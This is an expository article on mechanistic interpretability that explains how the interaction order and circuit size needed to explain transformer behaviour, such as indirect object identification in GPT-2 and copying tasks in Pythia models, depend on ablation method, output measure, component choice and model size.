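# How the interaction order needed to explain model behavior changes with model size

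## Interaction order, circuit size and how ablation measures them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behavior by what its internal parts compute. In its basic experiment, researchers disable part of the network and record how the output changes. Disabling parts one at a time often isn't enough, because the damage from losing several parts can differ from the sum of the damage from losing each one alone. Two parts may do the same job, so that the network can lose either without harm but not both, or one part may be useless without another. An explanation then has to describe what pairs, triples or larger groups do together. Its interaction order is the size of the largest group it has to consider.

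Interaction order differs from circuit size, which is the number of parts, or of connections between them, that a behavior depends on. The two are easy to confuse because a large mechanism sounds complicated, and because most research on how explanations change as models grow has measured size. Interaction order determines how many combinations of parts there are to check. For example, a network with 144 parts has 10,296 pairs of parts and 487,344 triples.

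### A transformer and a running example

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. In each layer, components read from the stream and add their outputs back into it. Attention heads move information between positions; a head "attends" to an earlier token when it takes information from that token's position. MLP layers, made of simple units called neurons, transform the information within one position. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A component is any part of the model that researchers choose to treat as one unit, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a learned feature (a direction in the vectors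 found by a separate training procedure).

The most studied behavior of this kind is indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does it, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their main measure was the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The procedure they found amounts to listing the names, striking out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. It runs through 26 heads of seven types:

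- Previous token heads copy information about a name to the position just after it.
- Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before.
- Induction heads give the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads have written.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
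- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Backup name mover heads do little of this copying in the intact model, and take it over when the name movers are gone.

### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the average output of earlier ones as a fixed background. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. This average preserves the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but not which name occurred twice. Resample ablation replaces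 the output with the component's output on a single other input.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of a behavior. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does this when everything outside it is ablated. By this measure, the 26-head circuit reached 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how a faithful circuit can be incomplete. A model contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score but miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second test, completeness, which requires that removing the same group of heads from the circuit and from the full model reduces performance by the same amount. The circuit in the thought experiment fails this test because,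 when all of its heads are removed, the full model can still produce the answer with the other circuit.

In circuit research, interactions show up in tests of completeness, because completeness is a claim about what happens when several components are removed at once. Wang and colleagues found that the full IOI circuit did well when they removed random groups of heads or all the heads of one type. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful but failed these checks. The full circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. When the researchers searched step by step for the groups that exposed the largest disagreement, they found some where the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect. Those groups mixed heads of several types and had no obvious meaning.

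### Splitting a joint effect into interactions

Write E(M) for the fall in the output measure when researchers ablate all the components in a set M in the same run. For a single component, the interaction term is just its effect: I(1) = E(1). For a pair it is whatever remains after subtracting the two single effects:

I(1,2) = E(1,2) − E(1) − E(2)

For a triple, one takes the joint effect and subtracts the three single terms and the three pair terms. The general rule for a group T is

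I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|A|) · E(A), summed over all subsets A of T,

where |T| is the number of components in T and ablating nothing has effect zero. Adding the terms back up recovers the joint effect exactly:

E(M) = Σ I(T), summed over all nonempty subsets T of M.

This is the Möbius transform, which came to interpretability from cooperative game theory. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) uses it to describe what coalitions of players achieve beyond what their members achieve separately. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ablated transformer heads and defines the interaction order of a term as |T|, the number of components in its group.

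The decomposition exists for any model and any set of components, so we learn nothing about a model by writing it down. Experiments can show which terms are far from zero.

### Three toy cases

Take n components and a behavior that starts out intact. In an additive sum, each component contributes one unit regardless of the others. With redundant copies, any one of the components can produce the whole behavior, which is a logical OR. In a chain every component is needed, a logical AND. For n = 3 the rule gives these numbers:

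| | Additive sum | Redundant copies (OR) | Chain (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from ablating one component | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from ablating two | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from ablating all three | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Each single term | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each pair term | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The triple term | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The additive case has no nonzero terms above order 1, whatever the value of n. With redundant copies, only the term for the full group is nonzero, so the whole effect is of order n, and ablating fewer than all n copies shows nothing. Gong and colleagues prove a version of this: a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can get identical values on every score computed by examining components singly in the intact model. In the chain, each single ablation shows the full damage, and the higher-order terms correct for counting the same loss several times. These terms are positive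 for odd orders and negative for even ones. For n = 3, the single terms add 3, the pair terms subtract 3 and the triple term adds 1, giving the true damage of 1.

Circuit size does not determine interaction order. If a thousand components contribute additively, the circuit size is 1,000 but the interaction order is 1, and a thousand single ablations describe the circuit fully. Three redundant copies of a component have a circuit size of 3 and an interaction order of 3. A larger model could therefore spread a task over many more components without raising the interaction order, or it could keep its circuits small and duplicate them, which would raise it.

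Nor does a dramatic joint effect settle the order. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small still does IOI well after the ablation of any one MLP layer except the first, and fails when all the MLP layers after the first go together. That might be redundancy. It might equally be eleven layers that each supply a small separate share, which is order 1. Only the ablations in between could tell. (For the name movers and their backups there is better evidence, since Gong and colleagues measured a joint effect 1.9 times the sum of the single ones.)

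### The order needed

In a real model, hardly any term is exactly zero, so under the strict definition the interaction order would nearly always equal the number of components. The order needed is more useful. It is the smallest order at which an explanation predicts a specified set of ablations to a specified accuracy.

Computer science has a close precedent. *How Low Can Approximate Degree and Quantum Query Complexity be* (2012) distinguishes the exact degree of a yes-or-no function, which is the number of variables in its largest term, from its approximate degree, which is the lowest degree of any polynomial that stays within 1/3 of the function on every input. For n redundant copies, the exact degree is n. *The Polynomial Method Strikes Back* (2017) cites a proof that the approximate degree of both OR and AND grows only as the square root of n, for any fixed tolerance below 1. For a hundred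 copies, that is ten, up to a constant factor. With three copies, exact prediction takes order 3, a tolerance of 1/8 lowers this to order 2, and a tolerance of 1/3 lowers it to order 1, a linear function of the number of ablated copies.

Those bounds require the prediction to hold for every possible ablation. Accuracy on average is a much weaker requirement, and it can be misleading. With ten redundant copies there are 1,024 possible ablations, and only the one that removes all ten does any damage. An explanation that always predicts "no damage" is right in the other 1,023 cases, so it would pass a test on random groups at order 0 even though it misses the entire mechanism.

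The accuracy of a lower-order explanation also depends on how it is built. The obvious method, computing the Möbius terms and dropping all those above some order, can be badly wrong. For the three redundant copies, dropping everything above pairs leaves no terms, so the prediction is zero damage even when all three copies are ablated, an error of 1. The least-squares fit of the same degree is off by only 1/8 on each of the eight possible ablations. It puts 1/2 on each pair, −1/4 on each single component and 1/8 on the constant. Marichal and Mathonet give the general formula, in which each coefficient of the best fit equals the Möbius term plus a weighted sum of the larger terms that contain it. Truncation has a larger error on chains. For a chain of ten components, stopping at pairs gives 10 − 45 = −35, a prediction that ablating everything would improve the behavior by 35 times its full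 value. The two methods give the same coefficients when the function has no terms above the chosen order, so that truncation removes nothing. *Learning to Understand* (2024) states this condition for one standard family of interaction scores.

So a pair's interaction score depends on the cutoff. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) includes this dependence in its definition, where the scores are the coefficients of the most faithful polynomial up to a chosen maximum order. The fit also depends on how heavily each ablation is weighted. In Marichal and Mathonet's example, translated into components, a behavior fails once any two of three components are gone. With all ablations weighted equally, the interaction between two of the components is 0. It approaches +1 if the third is nearly always present, because the other two then back each other up, and −1 if the third is nearly always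 missing, because both are then needed.

The choice of output measure can create interactions between components whose effects are otherwise additive. Suppose three components each add 1.2 to the logit difference, with no interactions. The probability of the right name, counting only the two names as possible answers, falls from 0.973 to 0.917 with one component ablated, to 0.769 with two and to 0.5 with all three. Measured in probability, each single term is about 0.057, each pair term 0.092 and the triple term 0.028. The order rises from 1 to 3 for the same model because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

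The choice of ablation method also affects the results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit under several reasonable variations. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness substantially, in one version to a median well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's stated positions. They also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit could be worked out. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Miller and colleagues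 conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the ablation method and the measure are specified. The interaction order needed also depends on these choices, since changing the method can add components to the circuit or remove them.

Averaging over prompts can also hide interactions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact effects for each connection of GPT-2 small on individual IOI sentences and found that they vary a great deal from one sentence to the next. If interactions vary in sign as well, they can cancel in the average. For example, if two components are redundant on half of the prompts and both necessary on the other half, the pair term is +1 on the first half and −1 on the second. On average, each single ablation has an effect of 0.5 and the joint ablation has an effect of 1, so the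 pair looks additive although it is not additive on any prompt.

The interaction order also depends on what counts as a component, since three redundant heads treated as one component have order 1. A claim about the order needed to explain a behavior therefore means little unless it specifies the components, inputs, ablation method, output measure and tolerated error. Comparisons between small and large models have to keep all of these the same, or at least comparable.

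### Noising, denoising and logic gates

All three toy cases started from the intact model and broke parts of it, but one can also start from a broken run and repair it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes both directions. Each needs a clean prompt, such as the IOI sentence, and a corrupted prompt that changes or removes the answer. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites chosen components with their values from the corrupted run. If the behavior breaks, those components were necessary to maintain it. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and overwrites chosen components with their clean values. If the behavior returns, those components were sufficient to restore it.

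Noising and denoising can identify different components, as a toy case with two components that feed a third shows. If both are needed (AND), corrupting either one breaks the behavior, so noising finds both. Restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If either is enough (OR), corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one fully recovers the behavior, so denoising finds both. Changing direction therefore swaps the OR and AND columns in the table above. For example, three redundant copies measured from the corrupted side have single terms of 1, pair terms of −1 and a triple term of 1. The highest order is 3 in both directions, at least when these components carry all of the difference between the two prompts, but the direction determines whether testing one component at a time gives any sign that they matter.

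The corrupted prompt also determines which properties an experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corrupted prompts for IOI. Changing only the final "John" to "Mary" swaps the two names' roles, so the experiment traces the value and position of the indirect object. Replacing all the names with three different ones removes the repetition, so the experiment picks up every component that deals with repetition.

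Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus a term for the interaction between the component and the paths that carry information around it. For one IOI name mover, the denoising effect is 2.575 and the noising effect is 0.294. They prove that the interaction term is zero when the later layers respond to the changes in a straight-line (affine) way, and that it tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are close. On IOI in GPT-2 small, noising and denoising rank the heads almost alike when the corruption swaps the names (a rank correlation of 0.919, where 1 means identical rankings). When the corruption replaces them with three unrelated names, the correlation is 0.509. An experiment can therefore miss most of a model's interactions or reveal them, depending on the corrupted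 prompt.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, which differ in how a receiving component responds to the components that feed it. In an ADDER gate, the inputs simply add. The paper shows that a search for circuits recovers complete ADDER gates with either noising or denoising, but recovers complete AND gates only with noising and complete OR gates only with denoising.

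Some search methods, such as the widely used ACDC, test connections one at a time. When such a search corrupts the first input of an OR gate, the output doesn't change because the second input is enough to keep the gate on. The search therefore discards the first input as unimportant and leaves it corrupted. Corrupting the second input then makes the gate fail, so the search keeps that one. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order of the search. Methods that estimate each connection's effect with all the others intact, such as edge attribution patching (EAP), find neither input. Chen and colleagues confirmed both outcomes in a one-layer toy transformer that they built to contain each gate. Most circuit discovery relies on this kind of corruption, called noising, and redundancy is what it detects worst. A count of the components in a circuit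 found by noising is therefore likely to be too low wherever the model has redundant components.

Their remedy is to run both noising and denoising. They label connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they then removed one or two connections into the same receiving component, thirty times for each receiver, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing two AND connections had about as much effect as removing one, removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections had clearly more effect than removing one. The labels also fit the known head types. OR gates nearly always joined heads of the same type, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

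The combined circuits did better on completeness. Removing one from the model hurt task performance more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of connections, as one would expect if the noising circuit had missed redundant connections. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. At 1,000 connections on IOI, two noising circuits from different random seeds differed in about 22 more connections than two combined circuits did when both were found with ACDC, and in about 90 more with EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep. The combined circuits were not significantly more faithful, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This fits the theory, since one input of an OR gate is enough to preserve the behavior.

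The gate counts are less reliable. ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of the three kinds, whereas EdgePruning finds far more ADDER connections in the same model, so the proportions reflect the search method at least as much as GPT-2. Sorting the connections also requires noising and denoising circuits of matching size, because a mismatch causes ADDER connections to be misclassified as AND or OR. A gate's label also doesn't specify its interaction order. An OR gate with three inputs has order 3 and one with ten inputs has order 10, but removing one or two connections has the same effect on both.

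## How circuit size changes with model size

Testing whether circuits grow with model size requires models that differ in little besides size. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI that range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text and published 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each.

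### The first measurements

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in the six Pythia models from 70 million (70M) to 2.8 billion (2.8B) parameters. They used IOI and three other tasks, all simple enough for small models. In the gendered pronoun task, a model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". In Greater-Than, it should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. In subject-verb agreement, it should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", even though the nearer noun is singular.

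Ablating every connection at every checkpoint would have taken far too long, so the researchers estimated the effects with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that uses the model's gradients to score all connections together. They ranked the connections by score and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, limiting the search to circuits with at most 5% of the model's connections. Then they counted the heads and MLP layers in each circuit and averaged the counts over training.

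Larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns, where 1 would mean that the points fall on a rising straight line. But these correlations are based on only six models. With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for Greater-Than does. The averages also include checkpoints from early in training, when the models could not yet do the tasks and, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, the circuits generally meant little. The 70M model never learned IOI.

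Because the tasks were easy, every model except the smallest did about equally well by the end of training, so better performance can't explain the extra components in the larger models. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching an answer, would show different trends.

The procedure behind IOI changed much less with model size than the number of components did. Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit in the 160M model and then measured, in models up to 2.8B, how much of the effect passed through the same steps. For example, they ablated the influence of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers and divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating everything that feeds the name movers. These ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. One small difference was that the 160M model doesn't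 use duplicate token heads, while the other models do. Individual heads also changed roles during training. One name mover in the 160M model stopped doing that job after about 30 billion tokens, while the model's performance held steady. It remains unclear what the extra components in the larger models contribute.

### Count and share in 75 circuits

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured circuit size by counting connections instead of components in the five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B. Their main task was copying. The prompt gives five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten distractor words and then the first five again, and the model should produce the sixth. They built five versions of the task from rarer and more common words, and drew three independent sets of prompts for each. They found one circuit per set, so 15 per model and 75 in total,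 using ACDC, which discards a connection if removing it changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

The first four columns of numbers in the table below are averages over each model's 15 circuits. KL divergence measures how far a circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, and is 0 when they are identical. The last column comes from a separate check, explained below.

| Pythia model | Connections in the model | Connections kept | Share kept | KL divergence | Connections kept at one common threshold |
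|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% | 0.25 | 590 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 1,406 | 12.3% | 0.29 | 1,396 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 0.32 | 2,073 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% | 0.52 | 1,425 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 0.56 | 2,097 |

From the smallest model (70M) to the largest (1.4B), the number of connections in the circuit rises more than fivefold, while their share of the total falls to less than a tenth of its starting value. Across the five conditions, the share is 29–32% at 70M and 2.5–3.2% at 1.4B. Count and share move in opposite directions between every pair of neighboring sizes, including from 410M to 1B, where the count drops and the share rises.

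That odd step comes from the shape of the models. The 410M model has 24 layers of 16 heads and the 1B model has 16 layers of 8, so the bigger model has far fewer but wider components. A component can send its output to any later layer, so the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A circuit can therefore grow in step with the number of components and still shrink as a share of the possible connections. This is close to what happened from 70M to 1.4B, where the number of heads and MLP layers rises 7.6-fold, from 54 to 408, and the number of connections in the circuit rises 5.6-fold. Whether circuits appear to grow or get sparser with scale therefore depends on whether they are measured by count or by share.

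The counts also depend on the threshold that stops the search, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used a different one for each model. They tried eleven thresholds and dropped any that another threshold beat on both size and KL divergence. They then filtered the rest by accuracy, KL divergence and an expected size range for each model, and picked one by hand. Because they filtered by expected size, the reported sizes partly reflect what they expected to find. The thresholds just above and below the chosen one give circuits that differ in size by a factor of two to three.

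They reported the counts at those neighboring thresholds as a check on their results, and one threshold, 0.00063, appears for all five models. The last column of the table lists the counts at this threshold, each from one search on one set of prompts. Here the large count at 410M disappears. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, and their circuits have 2,073 and 2,097 connections. The 160M and 1B models have similar numbers of possible connections, and their circuits have 1,396 and 1,425. The larger model has over three times as many parameters in the first pair and over six times as many in the second, yet the circuits in each pair are almost the same size. At other thresholds where the same comparisons are possible, the circuit sizes differ by less than 10%. On this task, circuit size seems to follow the number of components a model has and to depend very little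 on how wide they are.

Circuits in larger models matched the full model less closely, even at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.00063, the KL divergence was 0.28 for the 160M model and 0.50 for the 1.4B model. Across the full set of 75 circuits, it rose with each increase in model size, from 0.25 to 0.56. The larger models' circuits would presumably need more connections to match as closely as the small models' circuits do, so their connection counts are probably too low for a fair comparison. The searches also used fewer prompts on larger models because of memory limits, with 256 for the two smallest and 64 for the largest.

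On the second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits were much smaller and grew at every step, from 30 connections to 99, 133, 151 and 386. The thresholds differed again. The 70M model had the loosest and the 1.4B model the strictest, which exaggerates the first and last increases. The middle three models shared a threshold, and circuit size grew by about half across them. The task made more difference than model size or threshold. In the 1.4B model, copying took about six times as many connections as agreement.

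The search method can affect how fast circuits appear to grow with model size, as well as how large they appear. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits with as many connections as the ACDC circuits recovered at most 15% of the model's accuracy on copying. To recover half of the model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many connections as ACDC in the 70M model, two to three times as many in the next three models and five times as many in the 1.4B model. Measured this way, circuits would grow about 18-fold from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 5.6-fold for ACDC. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG, so some of the growth they saw may come from the method. Their 5% limit could have had a similar effect, since 5% of the 70M model's connections is only 66 by Bayat Makou and colleagues' count.

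Other comparisons also show that circuit size depends on the method used to find the circuit. In *APP* (2025), circuits found by pruning whole attention heads were much larger than circuits with the same performance found by path patching, a slower method that tests individual routes through the model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports substantially smaller GPT-2 circuits than earlier methods found. The choice of prompts also affects how large a circuit is needed. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), circuits with a fixed number of connections were much less faithful on prompts where the full model's effect on the output scores was small, so meeting a fixed standard of faithfulness on those prompts would take a larger circuit.

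### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a model copies rare words by a different mechanism than common ones. The circuits they found for rare and common words contained different connections, but repeated searches on words of the same frequency disagreed nearly as much, so the differences between them are weak evidence of separate mechanisms. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the 1.4B model, it averaged 0.385 for two searches on the same frequency band and 0.366 for searches on different bands. In the 70M model, the averages were 0.795 and 0.763.

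The circuits nonetheless performed the same function. A circuit tested on prompts from another search in the same frequency band scored 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own prompts. Connections found for only one band helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In the four models above 70M, when the researchers replaced the model's internal state on one band with its state on another, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time.

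To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, the same search found circuits that did not transfer from one rule to the other.

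A circuit's size is therefore the size of one acceptable circuit among many. Two searches on the 1.4B model each returned about 2,280 connections. They shared about 1,270 of these and found about 3,290 distinct connections in total (a Jaccard index of 0.385). In the 70M model, two searches shared roughly 360 connections and found roughly 460 in total. Circuits therefore grow 3.5-fold between the two models if only the shared connections count, and sevenfold if every connection found by either search counts. Searches also agree less on the larger model. In the 70M model, 68–73% of the connections recurred in all three searches on the same band, compared with 21–27% in the 1.4B model. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite similar results from Méloux and others, who checked every possible circuit in toy networks trained on logical functions and found that the number of valid circuits rose dramatically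 with network size.

This resembles a limited kind of redundancy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a circuit's connections and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the rest. The models therefore do not contain a complete second circuit in parallel, like the one in Wang and colleagues' thought experiment, because it would have kept working. In the models above 70M, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. For the rest of the circuit, the search seems to choose among connections that can replace one another. The intact model may use several such routes at once, or the search may choose arbitrarily among connections that each matter little. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider both possible and say that ablating several circuits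 together would provide the missing evidence.

A circuit that stays the same from prompt to prompt may still consist largely of components that have little to do with the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, from five models of 2B to 4B parameters. They took the highest-scoring components for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then kept those that appeared for at least half of the prompts. When they scored components with EAP-IG and limited circuits to 10% of the model's components, 89% of a typical prompt's circuit came from this shared set. (In a 1B model, OLMo-2-1B, this reuse was highest early in training and then declined.) Yet ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second scoring method, the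 difference was 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (Jaccard index 0.23) than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

Li and Subramani trace the lack of specificity to MLP layers that enter the circuits of nearly every task. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific. These MLP layers could also affect the Pythia counts, because deeper models have more of them, with 6 at 70M and 24 at 1.4B. If most of them enter every circuit, the number of components will rise with depth whatever the task. Li and Subramani's data cannot show whether circuits grow with model size, because they fixed the share of components in each circuit in advance. A 10% share is about 23 components in Gemma 2 2B and 119 in Qwen3 4B.

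### Larger models

The first circuit study of a very large model, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), examined how Chinchilla, a 70B model from DeepMind, produces the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. It found that 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the positive direct contributions to the right letter's score. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so these components are less than 1% of its 5,200 heads and MLP layers. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 components from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

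The 45 components are only the last stage of the mechanism. They depend on earlier components, including heads that collect information from the text of the right answer and a large set of MLP layers in the first half of the model. Lieberum and colleagues describe what their method finds as a cross-section of the circuit. There is also no small model to compare it with, because the 1B and 7B Chinchilla models scored 25% and 26% when they had to give the letter, which is chance level for four options. The 70B model scored 68%.

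*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gave a full count of the connections in circuits from a 13B-parameter model. Its method adjusts all connections together by gradient descent, rewarding circuits that are small and close to the full model. On GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits for a varied set of IOI sentences had 2.65 times fewer connections than the next-best method's and were just as faithful. The method was then applied to CodeLlama-13B on logical expressions, once with written instructions and once with worked examples in the prompt. In both cases, a circuit with about 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million connections, or roughly 1,550, matched the full model's performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues found more connections than this for copying in a model a tenth of the size. The tasks, search methods and definitions of a connection all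 differ, so this comparison doesn't show that circuits shrink as models grow. It does show that a 13B model can do a simple reasoning task with a circuit no larger than those in the Pythia models.

Estimates of circuit size can differ widely for the same model. *Query Circuits* (2025) searches for circuits that explain the answer to a single prompt. On Llama-3-8B, 5,000 connections, or 0.3% of the model, reached a faithfulness score that EAP-IG did not reach with 300,000. The EAP-IG result would suggest a mechanism at least 60 times as large. The paper also gives another reason to distrust circuit sizes reported as a percentage of a model's connections, which is that a larger model can have fewer connections. By its count, Llama-3-8B has 1.6 million, while GPT-2 XL, with only 1.5B parameters, has 2.2 million.

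Work from 2026 on larger models mostly identifies important heads and does not look for the smallest circuit. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts heads by their role in logic problems, in models that include Qwen3-14B. It assigns roles to 323–377 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about a third of the total, and to 307–314 in Mistral-7B. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), whose models include Llama-3.1-70B, uses a statistical test to find heads with a significant effect. The number of heads that pass such a test depends partly on the number of prompts, and the test may miss redundant heads because they may have no detectable effect.

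A model's design may affect its circuits more than its size does. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three kinds of circuit in six models and finds that the type of attention predicts how concentrated a circuit is more reliably than the number of parameters does. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their internal computations to save memory, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and ablating those heads broke the behavior cleanly. Models of similar size with separate computations for every head had diffuse circuits that were hard to disable by ablating specific heads. The Pythia models all use separate computations for every head, so a trend measured in them may not hold for models with grouped-query attention.

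### What a count implies about interaction order

If a circuit were complete, the interaction order could not exceed the number of components in it. This limit is weaker when more than one circuit can explain the same behavior, because a component outside the circuit may be able to replace one inside it, and the circuit leaves out the interaction between them.

Below the ceiling, the result depends on which of the three toy cases a behavior resembles. Suppose a small model computes a behavior with 10 components and a large one with 100, and researchers search each for the smallest circuit that keeps 80% of the behavior:

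| | Circuit size, small model | Circuit size, large model | Interaction order, small model | Interaction order, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal additive shares | 8 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant copies (OR) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chain (AND) | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The growth that Tigges and colleagues measured is therefore what we would expect if the work were spread over more components or done in longer chains. Duplication alone would not have produced it, because the search keeps only one copy.

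Redundancy would appear instead as disagreement between repeated searches, which did increase with size in the Pythia models. This is only a hint of redundancy, because additive components can also produce disagreement. If two searches each keep an arbitrary 80 of 100 equal contributors, they will share about 64, a Jaccard index of 0.67, even though the interaction order is 1. The finding that larger models use the same kinds of heads for IOI is just as ambiguous, because extra name movers might each supply part of the effect or duplicate one another, and only joint ablations could distinguish these cases.

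## Whether the choice of components changes the answer

Much recent work divides models into smaller parts than attention heads and MLP layers, which each do many unrelated jobs. These parts are single neurons, learned features or individual weights. Using them changes the interaction order as well as the circuit size, because one of these parts may already contain the result of an interaction.

### A product of two components

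Suppose a model's output is y = ab, where a and b are the values of two components. On an input where a = 3 and b = 4, y = 12. Setting a, b or both to zero reduces the output to 0, so the two single effects and the joint effect are each 12. The interaction term is the joint effect minus the two single effects, 12 − 12 − 12 = −12. Because this term is not zero, the order is 2. With mean ablation, the term is −(a − ā)(b − b̄), where ā and b̄ are the average values, so it is zero only if one of the components is at its average.

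If a researcher finds another component, c, that already stores ab, the output can be written as y = c. Ablating c alone explains the output, so the order is 1, even though the model and its output haven't changed. The interaction between a and b is still needed to explain how c gets its value.

A dictionary, meaning a set of learned features, can also lower the interaction order, even if every feature is just an on-off switch. Let a and b be digits from 0 to 9, and let the dictionary have one feature for each of the 100 possible pairs. The feature for the pair (3, 4) is on only when a = 3 and b = 4, and it adds their product, 12, to the output. The output is then a sum over single features, so the order is 1, but 100 features have replaced two components. Three digits would take 1,000 features. A finer dictionary can therefore lower the order by using many more features. This increase is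 easy to miss because only one of the features is on for any given prompt.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds numbers partly in this way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used learned features to trace how the model completes "36+59=". Some of these, called lookup table features, are active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and they promote a sum ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the lookup table features weakened too, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

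Ameisen and colleagues also show why such an intermediate step is necessary. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If a feature for "the sum is 5" read the two digits directly, its totals for 1+4 and 2+3 would add up to the same amount as its totals for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use the same digits in the same positions. A feature that was active for both 1+4 and 2+3 would therefore also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, where the sum is 4 or 6. The model therefore first needs features for particular pairs of digits. Each of these is an AND gate, and later features can add up their outputs.

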